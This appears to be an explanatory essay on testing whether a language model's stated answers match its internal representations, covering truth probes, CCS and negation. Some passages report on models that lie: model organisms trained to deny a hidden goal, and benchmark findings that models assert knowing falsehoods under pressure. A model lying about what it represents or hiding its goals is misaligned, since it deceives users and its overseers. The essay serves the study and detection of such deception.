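# Testing whether a language model's stated beliefs match its internal representation of the world

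## What would it mean for a model to say one thing and represent another?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT are language models trained further to hold a conversation. When a model answers a question, a researcher with access to the program can examine both the answer and the numbers the program computed while producing it. Some of those numbers carry information about the world, such as whether a sentence is true or where the pieces are on a game board. Sometimes that information and the answer disagree, and researchers have developed tests to find such cases and work out what happened.

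A model's *stated belief* is what it asserts about the world in its output text, and its *internal representation* is the information about the world in its internal numbers. If the two differ, the model might be lying. It might also be that the answer depends on a badly placed cutoff, that something in the conversation changed what the model represents, or that the test is faulty. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of how the model produces an answer.

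### From a sentence to an answer

The sentence "The city of Paris is in Spain." follows the template "The city of [city] is in [country].", which Marks and Tegmark (2023) used in *The Geometry of Truth* to produce simple true and false statements for experiments on language models. To test whether a model labels the sentence true or false, a researcher can add "This statement is:" and see whether the next word is TRUE or FALSE.

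Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain the design by following a piece of text through it. The program first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. It then replaces each token with a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and mixes in the token's position in the text. At this point the list for "Spain" is a sort of context-free dictionary entry that contains nothing about Paris.

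The list then passes through a stack of blocks, each with two parts. The first part, *attention*, brings in information from earlier tokens. It compares a list computed at the current position (the query) with lists computed at earlier positions (the keys), turns the matches into weights, and adds in the earlier positions' contents in proportion to those weights. In this way, information about Paris can reach the position of "Spain". The second part, a *multi-layer perceptron*, works on one position at a time. It combines what attention brought in and does much of the factual recall. For example, training can set the network's weights so that a strong signal for "Paris" going in produces a signal for "France" coming out.

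Both parts add their results to the running list, called the *residual stream*, without erasing what is already there. Each token has its own residual stream. The numbers that the network computes at any layer and token position are its *activations*. Information only moves forwards through the text, so the residual stream over "Paris" cannot hold anything about "Spain", which comes later. Activations can therefore encode a judgement on the whole sentence only at its end, and Marks and Tegmark took their readings over the full stop.

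After the last block, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into an *output score*, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If TRUE scores 1 and FALSE scores 3, and we ignore every other token, the probability of TRUE is 2.7 / (2.7 + 20.1), or about 12%, and that of FALSE is about 88%. The difference between the two scores, here 1 − 3 = −2, is the *logit margin*. The program then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

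### Three places to look

So there are three places where one might try to read what the model "believes" about Paris.

The emitted answer is the easiest to observe but also the crudest. If the program always picks the likelier word, a model that gives FALSE a probability of 88% and a model that gives it 51% both print FALSE. If the program instead draws at random according to these probabilities, the first model will still print TRUE about one time in eight, with no change inside the model.

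The output probabilities keep that detail. Marks and Tegmark, for instance, recorded the difference between the log probabilities of TRUE and FALSE (which equals the logit margin, because the softmax total cancels). The probability that a model gives to TRUE as a verdict on a sentence differs from the probability that it gives to the sentence as a piece of text. After the words "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B rated "France" the most probable country to come next, which makes the sentence false. The correlation between truth and text probability was 0.85 for plain city statements but −0.63 for the same statements with "not" added, where the more probable statements tended to be false.

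The activations are the third place, and the hardest to read, because at each layer and token they are a list of numbers, typically thousands of them. We can still interpret them because networks seem to encode many properties, possibly including truth, as *directions*. If we treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, how far the point lies along a direction shows how strongly the network represents the matching property.

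These three readings need not agree. If a model is instructed to answer every question wrongly, its output scores should favour TRUE for the Paris sentence. But to be reliably wrong, it plausibly has to compute that the sentence is false, and that intermediate result may still be in the residual stream when the model outputs TRUE.

### Probes, and how to grade them

Researchers usually read activations with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activations alone. To build a probe for truth, they run several hundred statements known to be true or false through the language model, save the activations at each full stop, and fit a formula that separates the true statements from the false ones. Training the probe leaves the language model unchanged. The most common kind, the linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results, and converts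 the sum to a score between 0 and 1. Its weights define a direction in the space of possible activations.

If the probe performs well on statements that were not in its training data, the property is *decodable*. This does not show that the model uses the information. To test whether it does, researchers perform a *causal intervention*, in which they change the activations and check whether the output changes as predicted.

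The standard measure of a probe's performance is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is how often the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Here are four statements with invented scores.

| Statement | In fact | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | true | 0.9 |
| The city of Tokyo is in Japan. | true | 0.6 |
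| The city of Paris is in Spain. | false | 0.7 |
| The city of Chicago is in Canada. | false | 0.2 |

There are four ways to pair a true statement with a false one. The France sentence scores higher than both false ones. The Tokyo sentence scores higher than the Chicago sentence but lower than the Spain sentence, 0.6 to 0.7. The true statement scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

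AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the statements, so it can stay the same while accuracy falls. With a cutoff of 0.5, the probe above classifies three of the four statements correctly. If every score is halved, the ranking doesn't change and the AUROC is still 0.75, but all the scores are now below the cutoff, so the probe classifies all four statements as false and gets only two right. The halved scores contain the same information about truth, but the cutoff is now too high for them.

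### Honesty and accuracy

Accuracy compares a statement with the world. Honesty compares it with the internal state of whoever made it. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, put the distinction in logical form: a system is truthful if everything it states is true, honest if it believes everything it states, and undeluded if everything it believes is true. (The vocabulary shifts between papers. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, use "accuracy" for the match between belief and world, which is closer to "undeluded".) With Paris as the example, and accuracy as a property of the statement, the combinations look like this:

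| Case | Model states | Model represents | Honest? | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and honest | Paris is in France | Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Honest mistake | Paris is in Spain | Paris is in Spain | yes | no |
| Lie | Paris is in Spain | Paris is in France | no | no |
| Accidentally true lie | Paris is in France | Paris is in Spain | no | yes |

Philosophers have long taken the case in the bottom row seriously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants someone else to believe. The statement need not actually be false. In the entry's example, from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The comrade happens to be there,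 so the statement is true, but by this definition the prisoner has still lied.

Without the "Model represents" column, the table would not distinguish an honest mistake from a lie, or an accurate answer from an accidentally true lie. Checking answers against facts has the same limitation. A fact-checker can establish that "Paris is in Spain" is false, and do the same for ten thousand such statements, without learning whether the model represented any of them as false.

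*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation using two *model organisms*, which are models that researchers train to show some behaviour so that they can try out tests on them. Both models denied having a hidden goal, but only one had it, so its denials were lies and the other model's were honest. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, and a reader could not tell from them which denials were lies. A probe on the activations separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.995. At a cutoff fixed beforehand, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

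Accuracy and honesty do not always go together in ordinary models either. Ren and colleagues gave models a reason to assert something false, then asked about the same fact neutrally and compared the two answers. Across 27 models, accuracy tended to rise with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Those models date from early 2025 or before, but the pattern persists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a September model since replaced by version 5.2, describes it as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, although its net score on factual questions was higher than that of every other Claude model but one. Low honesty is not universal, however. On the benchmark Ren and colleagues used, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of about 45% for one model and 88.3% for another,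 counting only cases where the evaluators could tell what the model knew.

People call almost any false output a "hallucination", which adds to the confusion. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reserves that word for failures on a plain question, and "lying" for false answers that a model gives when it knows the truth and has an incentive to say otherwise.

For the purpose of setting rules, Evans and colleagues recommend something close to giving up on honesty and asking only for true statements. Anyone can check a statement against the world without first deciding what it means for a machine to believe something. They also point to a loophole in requiring honesty. If training rewards a falsehood and punishes dishonesty, a system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. This is a reasonable argument for a regulator, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know *why* the model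 put Paris in Spain, because better information would correct ignorance but not lying.

The table has no row for a model with no settled view, which Ren and colleagues handle by recording "no belief" when the neutral answers contradict each other. It also leaves out the speaker's intention, which the traditional definition of lying requires and which is hard to establish for a program. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid this problem by looking only for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intention. An answer in the top row can also still deceive. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, cites the American court case of a Mr Bronston. When an examiner asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, he replied that his company had once had one in Zurich, which was true, but he did not mention that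 he had also had personal accounts.

Here, "belief" is a working term for what a model takes to be true, as indicated by its internal state or by its answers when nothing pushes it to mislead. Whether anything inside a model should be called a belief is a separate question with its own criteria. Using the term still requires some way to measure what a model takes to be true. If researchers have no insight into this, honesty is "operationally undefined", according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

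### The families of test

Researchers use truth probes to look for a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. They use world-state probes to try to recover more detailed information, such as the position on a game board or the layout of a described scene, which they can compare with the model's moves or answers. Consistency checks test whether a model's answers to related questions can all be true together, or whether its answers stay the same across contexts, so they need no access to the activations. Tests of belief depth measure how firmly a model holds a belief. For example, *Believe It or Not* (2025) compares a model's representations of true statements with its representations of false facts that researchers implanted. Other tools translate activations into ordinary sentences, which a person can compare with what the model said.

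## How is a truth direction found inside a model?

A model trained only to predict text can benefit from tracking whether statements are true. The sentence after "The sun orbits the Earth" may well describe the idea as an old misconception, while the sentence after "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be about the other planets. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used this example to argue that a model's activations should carry information about truth. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, later showed one way this could happen. They trained a tiny one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tended to appear together, as did false ones. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps. Much later in training, it began to separate true statements from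 false ones along a direction, and its predictions improved.

So we have reason to expect a truth direction in larger models too. The search for one usually starts with statements that people have labelled true or false.

### The recipe with labels

The true and false statements used to find a truth direction should be simple enough that the model has very probably learned the relevant facts. Azaria and Mitchell built most of theirs from tables. For example, the row for hydrogen gives the true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and replacing the value with one from another row gives the false statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34".

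To find a truth direction, researchers must choose which layer and token to read activations from. Even a short sentence offers hundreds of combinations. Marks and Tegmark narrowed these down with a technique called patching. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", which makes the statement true, and saved the activations from that run. They reran the Chicago version many times, each time pasting in one saved activation, and recorded how far the output moved towards TRUE.

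Pasting had an effect at the city's name, at the statement's last word and full stop, and at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. The last word and full stop seemed the most likely place for a representation of truth, because the model had not yet reached the request for a verdict there. Marks and Tegmark took their full-stop readings from layer 15.

Other researchers try many layers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted a separate probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, always at the final token. For simple statements about cities, the probes were almost perfect from layer 4 of 32. For arithmetic, probes could read truth only at much later layers, presumably because the model first has to work out the sum. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, found the best layer between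 56% and 70% of the way through each of five small models. No single layer is right for everything, and a high score at an early layer can be misleading. The city probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked statements containing "not" almost exactly backwards.

There are two common ways to fit a direction, and a small example shows how they differ. Suppose a model had only two activations per token, and we recorded these invented values at the full stop.

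| Statement | In fact | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | true | (7, 4) |
| Oranjestad is in Aruba. | true | (5, 2) |
| Paris is in Spain. | false | (3, 4) |
| Oranjestad is in Canada. | false | (1, 2) |

For each city, the first number is 4 higher for the true statement than for the false one. Both numbers are 2 higher for Paris than for Oranjestad, so these activations also carry information about how famous the city is.

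The *difference-of-means* method subtracts the average of the false statements, (2, 3), from the average of the true ones, (6, 3), to get the truth direction, (4, 0). To score a statement, we subtract the midpoint between the two averages, (4, 3), multiply each resulting number by the matching number in the direction, and add the products. For "Paris is in France", subtracting the midpoint leaves (3, 1), so the score is 3 × 4 + 1 × 0 = 12. The other true statement scores 4, and the false ones score −4 and −12. If we label statements with scores above zero as true and the rest as false, all four labels are correct.

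*Logistic regression* instead adjusts the weights step by step to make the correct labels as probable as possible. When a straight line can separate the two groups, the weights move towards the line that leaves the widest gap between the groups. Here the resulting direction is (1, −1), which means subtracting the second number from the first. Both true statements give 3 and both false ones give −1, so the cutoff belongs at 1. The subtraction cancels the effect of fame, which raises both numbers equally.

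Logistic regression is therefore the better classifier in this example. A false statement about a city even more famous than Paris, with activations (5, 6), scores +4 on the difference-of-means probe, which wrongly classifies it as true. Its logistic regression score is 5 − 6 = −1, well below the cutoff, so it is correctly classified as false.

But (4, 0) better describes how truth changes the activations. Adding it to "Paris is in Spain" gives (7, 4), the point for "Paris is in France". The logistic direction, scaled so that it moves the average false score to the average true score, is (2, −2). Adding that to "Paris is in Spain" gives (5, 2), the point for "Oranjestad is in Aruba", which changes the fame of the city as well as the truth value.

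Marks and Tegmark made this argument for difference-of-means, which they call mass-mean probing. To correct its weakness as a classifier, they multiply the direction by the inverse of the covariance matrix, a table of how the activations vary together within each group. They do this when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements. The multiplication tilts the dividing line to cancel features such as fame, and the original direction can still be used for interventions.

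The two methods often classify about equally well. Armstrong and colleagues computed a direction from 50 labelled questions and came within 2.1 percentage points of logistic regression fitted to the same examples. Doubling the number of examples didn't help. The choice of what to subtract mattered far more. On multiple-choice science questions, subtracting the average activations for wrong answers from those for right answers gave Gemma-2-2B an accuracy of 66.5%. When they instead subtracted the activations for a question with no answer, the direction mostly reflected the presence of an answer, and accuracy was 27.6%, worse than the 44.4% from picking the answer most likely under the model.

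A probe trained and tested only on statements about cities might have learned something specific to cities rather than truth. The standard check is to leave a whole topic, or better, a whole kind of sentence, out of training and see whether the probe still works on it.

### Azaria and Mitchell: testing on an unseen topic

Azaria and Mitchell's dataset had 6,084 statements on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. Their probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it did not yield a single direction. For each topic, they trained the probe on the other five and tested it on that one.

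Average accuracy was 71% with activations from the best layer tested in OPT-6.7b, an early open model from Facebook. With LLaMA-2-7b it was 83%, ranging from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. Prompting OPT-6.7b to label the statements itself, with a few worked examples, gave about 54%, barely better than chance. This suggests that the activations held information the model didn't use in its answers, though its poor answers may also partly reflect its lack of training in following instructions.

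The results were weaker on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b itself had generated. At the usual cutoff of 0.5, accuracy was between 56% and 64% depending on the layer, although the AUROC was as high as 0.76. The probe classified about 70% of the sentences as true, when fewer than half were. After Azaria and Mitchell used some of the sentences to choose a new cutoff, between 0.81 and 0.91, accuracy on the rest rose to about 71% at the best layer. Some of the remaining errors may come from wrong labels. For example, the human judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, but it is true in winter.

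The study tested whether activations carry information about *truth*, which alone is not enough for a lie detector. Despite the paper's title, the experiments did not induce the model to lie. The sentences either came from outside the model or were its ordinary continuations of a true statement.

### Marks and Tegmark: transfer and intervention

Marks and Tegmark used much plainer statements and three sizes of LLaMA-2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Their statements covered cities, Spanish translations ("The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'") and comparisons of numbers. They also used negated versions of several sets, statements joined by "and" or "or", and three messier collections from earlier research.

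In the two larger models, every type of probe trained only on statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" labelled more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. The comparisons and translations seem to have little in common apart from being true or false. Including opposites in the training data helped, probably because it stops a probe from relying on a feature that correlates with truth in one kind of sentence and with falsehood in the other.

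The probes might be detecting plausible text rather than truth. To check, Marks and Tegmark trained separate probes on nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These plausibility probes did well on translations, where true statements also tend to be probable, but did worse than chance on datasets where true statements were less probable than false ones. The truth probes were therefore using more than plausibility.

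The researchers then tested whether the model uses the direction. They gave it a prompt with two labelled translations and a third without a label. If the third statement was false, they added the truth direction to the activations over the end of it, and if it was true, they subtracted the direction. They measured success by how much of the gap between true and false statements this closed. Suppose the probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE averages +0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, a gap of 1.2. If the intervention moves the false ones to +0.42, it has closed 1.02 of that gap, for a score of 0.85. A score of 0 means the intervention had no effect, and a score of 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones.

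| Direction fitted by | Trained on | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | cities and negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Logistic regression | cities and negations | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Difference of means | likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from statements about cities could make the model label "fruta means goat" as true. In the 13-billion-parameter model, difference-of-means worked far better for this than logistic regression. The two methods classified the translations about equally well, so accuracy alone could not have revealed the difference. This result fits the argument about (4, 0) and (2, −2).

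In the bottom row of the table, however, a direction fitted to plausible text, which is a poor guide to truth, still moved the answers a long way. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and probability are so strongly correlated (0.95) for these translations, but they list it among the questions they could not answer. A successful intervention therefore doesn't prove that the direction represents only truth. Because their statements are simple and uncontroversial, they also can't be used to distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

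A more recent experiment shows that the choice of direction matters. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, asked models whether a proposed answer was correct. They used difference-of-means to find the direction because more finely tuned probes transferred worse between answer formats. When the model had to answer Yes or No, adding one unit of the direction raised the logit margin in favour of "correct" by 2.39 on average, and the effect appeared in all 14 combinations of model and dataset. Random directions and directions fitted to shuffled labels had essentially no effect.

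### Contrast-Consistent Search: finding the direction without labels

All of this requires knowing which statements are true. That is easy for statements about cities, but the cases where people would most like to consult a model's internal state include those where they can't check the answer themselves. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method that needs no true/false labels. It uses the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. The method searches for a direction that follows this pattern, which may represent truth if few other features in the model follow it too.

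The method, *Contrast-Consistent Search* (CCS), starts with yes-or-no questions and answers each one both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model processes both versions, and the researcher saves the activations at the last token. CCS then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from each "No" activation. This removes the most obvious difference between the two versions, which is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No".

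A linear probe then turns each version into a probability of being true, *p*(Yes) and *p*(No). Training adjusts the probe's weights to make a penalty, the *loss*, as small as possible. The loss for one pair has two terms:

- consistency: (*p*(Yes) − (1 − *p*(No)))²
- confidence: the smaller of *p*(Yes) and *p*(No), squared

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything would meet that condition, so the confidence term pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. Here is the loss for some possible outputs on the question about cats.

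| *p*(Yes) | *p*(No) | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

If *p*(Yes) is 0.9 and *p*(No) is 0.2, the consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04. CCS then averages *p*(Yes) and 1 − *p*(No) to get 0.85, so its final answer is "Yes".

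The outputs 0.2 and 0.9 give the opposite answer with the same loss. CCS can sort questions into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group is the "Yes" group. Burns and colleagues scored both possible labelings and reported the higher accuracy, though they also sketched a way to choose between them without labeled data.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, which included film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. The average excludes a sixth model, T0, because its training had included most of the datasets. The models' own answers, with the cutoff adjusted so that half fell on each side, were 67.2% accurate, and logistic regression trained with labels was 83.7% accurate. CCS's accuracy also varied less with the wording of the prompt, by about 3 points compared with 6 for the models' answers.

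The most striking result came from prompts that began with wrongly answered questions. Most of the models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the prompt corrupted the model's answers but not its knowledge, though the drop may just be the effect of an unusual prompt, since a footnote in the paper reports that a prefix of *correctly* answered questions had a similar effect. Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on models that were actively lying, because they knew of no suitable test.

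### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Nothing in the CCS loss refers to truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, whether or not it has anything to do with knowledge. For example, a probe could output *p*(Yes) = 1 and *p*(No) = 0 for every question with an odd number of words, and the reverse for every question with an even number. In each pair the probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller is 0, so the loss is zero, even though the probe's answers depend only on the word count.

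They also proved that any existing CCS probe has a counterpart with the same loss that sorts the questions in whatever way one likes. (This second proof uses a corrected confidence term, because the original slightly favours low probabilities.)

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs show only that such probes exist in principle, not that a linear probe on real activations could implement one or that training would find it. Both depend on which features are prominent in the activations and have to be tested by experiment.

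Researchers used CCS to classify film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. This worked well with ordinary prompts. Then they planted a feature by adding the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the others. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. They ran CCS from 50 random starting points, and a substantial number of the resulting probes separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts with 100% accuracy. Simpler methods that look for the main division in the data also picked up the added words instead of the sentiment. Logistic regression with labels continued to work well, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews.

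A second experiment replaced "Banana" with a more natural distraction. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews, and added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The paper notes in a footnote that the probes might only be detecting whether Alice's word matches the word at the end of the prompt. The effect was weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, and became clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

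In a third experiment, earlier examples in the prompt showed Alice, an anti-capitalist, refusing to classify any text as being about a company. She gave no opinion on the text to be classified. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, though they did well on every other topic. The simpler methods mostly classified the company texts correctly.

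The consistency term may also add little, since most of the success of CCS seems to come from building the pairs. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, takes no account of negation. Burns and colleagues applied it to the differences between the paired activations and got 70.1% accuracy, against 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods also tended to give the same answers.

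### What became of the method

Collin Burns had already responded to this kind of objection in 2022. He argued that a model may have several truth-like features, but probably only a few, so researchers could list them and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each of those sets of beliefs is as consistent under negation as the truth is. Adding more rules of logic to the loss wouldn't obviously help, because a simulated person's beliefs can satisfy those too.

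This seems to me the stronger side of the argument, at least until somebody produces the short list.

Farquhar and colleagues concede that labels also pose a problem, since people can only label what they know. They leave open which problem is harder.

Other papers tried to repair CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) changes the normalisation step by sorting the activations into clusters and subtracting each cluster's average to remove distractions like the banana. This helps with planted words, but it can't distinguish a model's own knowledge from Alice's. CCS can also produce a good or a bad probe depending on its random starting point, so *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) replaces the search with a problem that has an exact solution. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) still builds on the original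 loss.

In other work, CCS now serves mainly as a baseline for newer methods. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compares it with ICM, another label-free algorithm. CCS scored 67% and ICM 77% on school mathematics problems; 63% and 90.9% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions; and 53% and 68% on the Alpaca benchmark. If anything, these comparisons favour CCS, because they use its best layer and the better of its two possible labellings. But the banana problem affects newer methods too. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested CCS and PCA probes alongside more recent techniques, and all of them became less accurate when the data contained a prominent feature other than truth.

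In separate 2026 studies, Poulis, Armstrong, Jang and their respective colleagues all went back to using labels to find truth directions. Jang and colleagues also compared paired activations without labels, giving a model the same input under different instructions. They used the differences to find and remove the part of the activations that reflects how the model has to phrase its verdict.

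## Does one truth direction work for every kind of statement?

A probe that has learned to recognise truth should classify "The earth orbits the sun" as true and its negation, "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", as false. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested this using Azaria and Mitchell's method on LLaMA-30b, an early open model from Meta. Without having trained on scientific statements, their probes labelled 81% to 83% of ordinary ones correctly, depending on the layer, but only 37% to 41% of negated ones, which is worse than guessing.

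Levinstein and Herrmann then made the test easier by adding the un-negated scientific statements to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature other than truth that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not in general.

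### A direction that flips with "not"

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) offers a less damaging explanation. It found that true and false statements separate along two directions in a model's activations. True statements always lie on the same side along the *general* truth direction, but the sides swap along the *polarity* direction when the sentence contains a negation.

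| Statement | In fact | General direction | Polarity direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | true | + | + |
| Paris is in Spain. | false | − | − |
| Paris is not in Spain. | true | + | − |
| Paris is not in France. | false | − | + |

The last column has a plus wherever the city is in the named country, so it roughly matches the result of checking that fact and ignoring any "not".

In the top two rows, the signs in the two columns are identical, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements can't separate the two directions and will usually use both. Suppose the polarity signal is three times as strong as the general one, so that true affirmative statements have activations (1, 3) and false ones (−1, −3). Subtracting the false average from the true average gives the direction (2, 6). "Paris is not in Spain" has activations (1, −3) and scores 1 × 2 − 3 × 6 = −16, so the probe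 classifies this true statement as false. The false statement "Paris is not in France" scores +16, so the probe classifies it as true, and it gets every other negated statement wrong in the same way.

If the general signal is stronger, with activations of (3, 1) and (−3, −1), the same procedure gives the direction (6, 2). "Paris is not in Spain" then scores 3 × 6 − 1 × 2 = +16, which correctly marks it as true. If the signals are equally strong, all negated statements score zero. Depending on the relative strength of the two signals, the same training method can therefore produce a probe that classifies negated statements correctly, gets them all backwards, or doesn't separate true from false.

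Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements makes the polarity part cancel out of the averages. The 550 negations that Levinstein and Herrmann mixed with more than 16,000 affirmative statements may have been too few. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained and tested new probes on negated statements, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A small neural network did about as well on these as on the original, un-negated ones. They attribute the earlier failure to the trained probe, since the model's internal representations did contain the information.

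### Retrieving, counting and calculating

Negation is a small change to a sentence. Poulis and colleagues used nine tasks to study what happens when a statement takes more work to check.

| Task | Example | Where truth becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| F0: one fact | The city of Paris is in France. | early to middle layers |
| F1: negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | early to middle layers |
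| F2: two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | early to middle layers |
| F3: counting, two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. | early to middle layers |
| F4: counting, five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | late layers |
| F5: two counts, six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece: … | late layers |
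| A1: one operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | late layers |
| A2: two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | late layers |
| A3: three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | late layers |

The model can handle F3 without counting, by checking the two cities separately. The probes' performance dropped when the list grew to three cities, and adding a fourth and fifth made little further difference, which suggests that the obstacle is counting itself.

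The same study gives a reason why negated statements were ranked in reverse in layers 4 to 10. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about a third. By layer 16, the general direction accounted for more than the polarity direction, whose share was shrinking. Over these layers, the backwards ranking in the example above becomes the correct one. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture reflects a stage of processing, not a fixed feature of how models represent truth. A natural reading is that the model first retrieves whether Paris goes with France and only later takes the "not" into account.

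That interpretation doesn't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result. Their probes did worse than chance even though they read from the last nine of LLaMA-30b's 60 layers, well after the model should have processed the "not". They used an older model, a more flexible kind of probe, and the last word of the sentence instead of the full stop. Any of these differences might be responsible.

Truth directions carry over better to some tasks than others. At layer 25, a probe trained on single sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on the F0, F1 and F2 statements. Sums and cities have little in common, so this is good evidence of something shared. But a probe trained on F3 scored only 0.57 on F4, while one trained on F4 itself scored 0.82. The activations therefore contained the information needed for F4, but along a direction that the F3 probe had not found.

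The truth direction accounted for much less of the variation in activations on the hardest tasks, about 1% for F4 and 0.5% for A3, compared with 17% for F0. Perhaps the models had not computed whether these statements were true. Poulis and colleagues did not look at the models' answers, so they can't say whether a model that fails the probe test would also answer the question wrongly. Their harder statements were also longer, and their models were small (2 to 9 billion parameters).

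### Asking for a verdict

All those readings came from models given only a statement. The researchers also tried putting "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For the simple facts, the truth direction with this prompt was almost perpendicular to the one without it. Differently worded instructions gave directions that closely matched each other.

Adding an instruction improved transfer in some cases. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic did poorly on simple facts without an instruction but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with one. Transfer to counting remained poor. Replacing the question with a nonsense sentence of the same length ("Green table running bright.") shifted the direction less and did not improve transfer. When the prompt included the question but not the final "Answer", the direction was much the same as for a bare statement.

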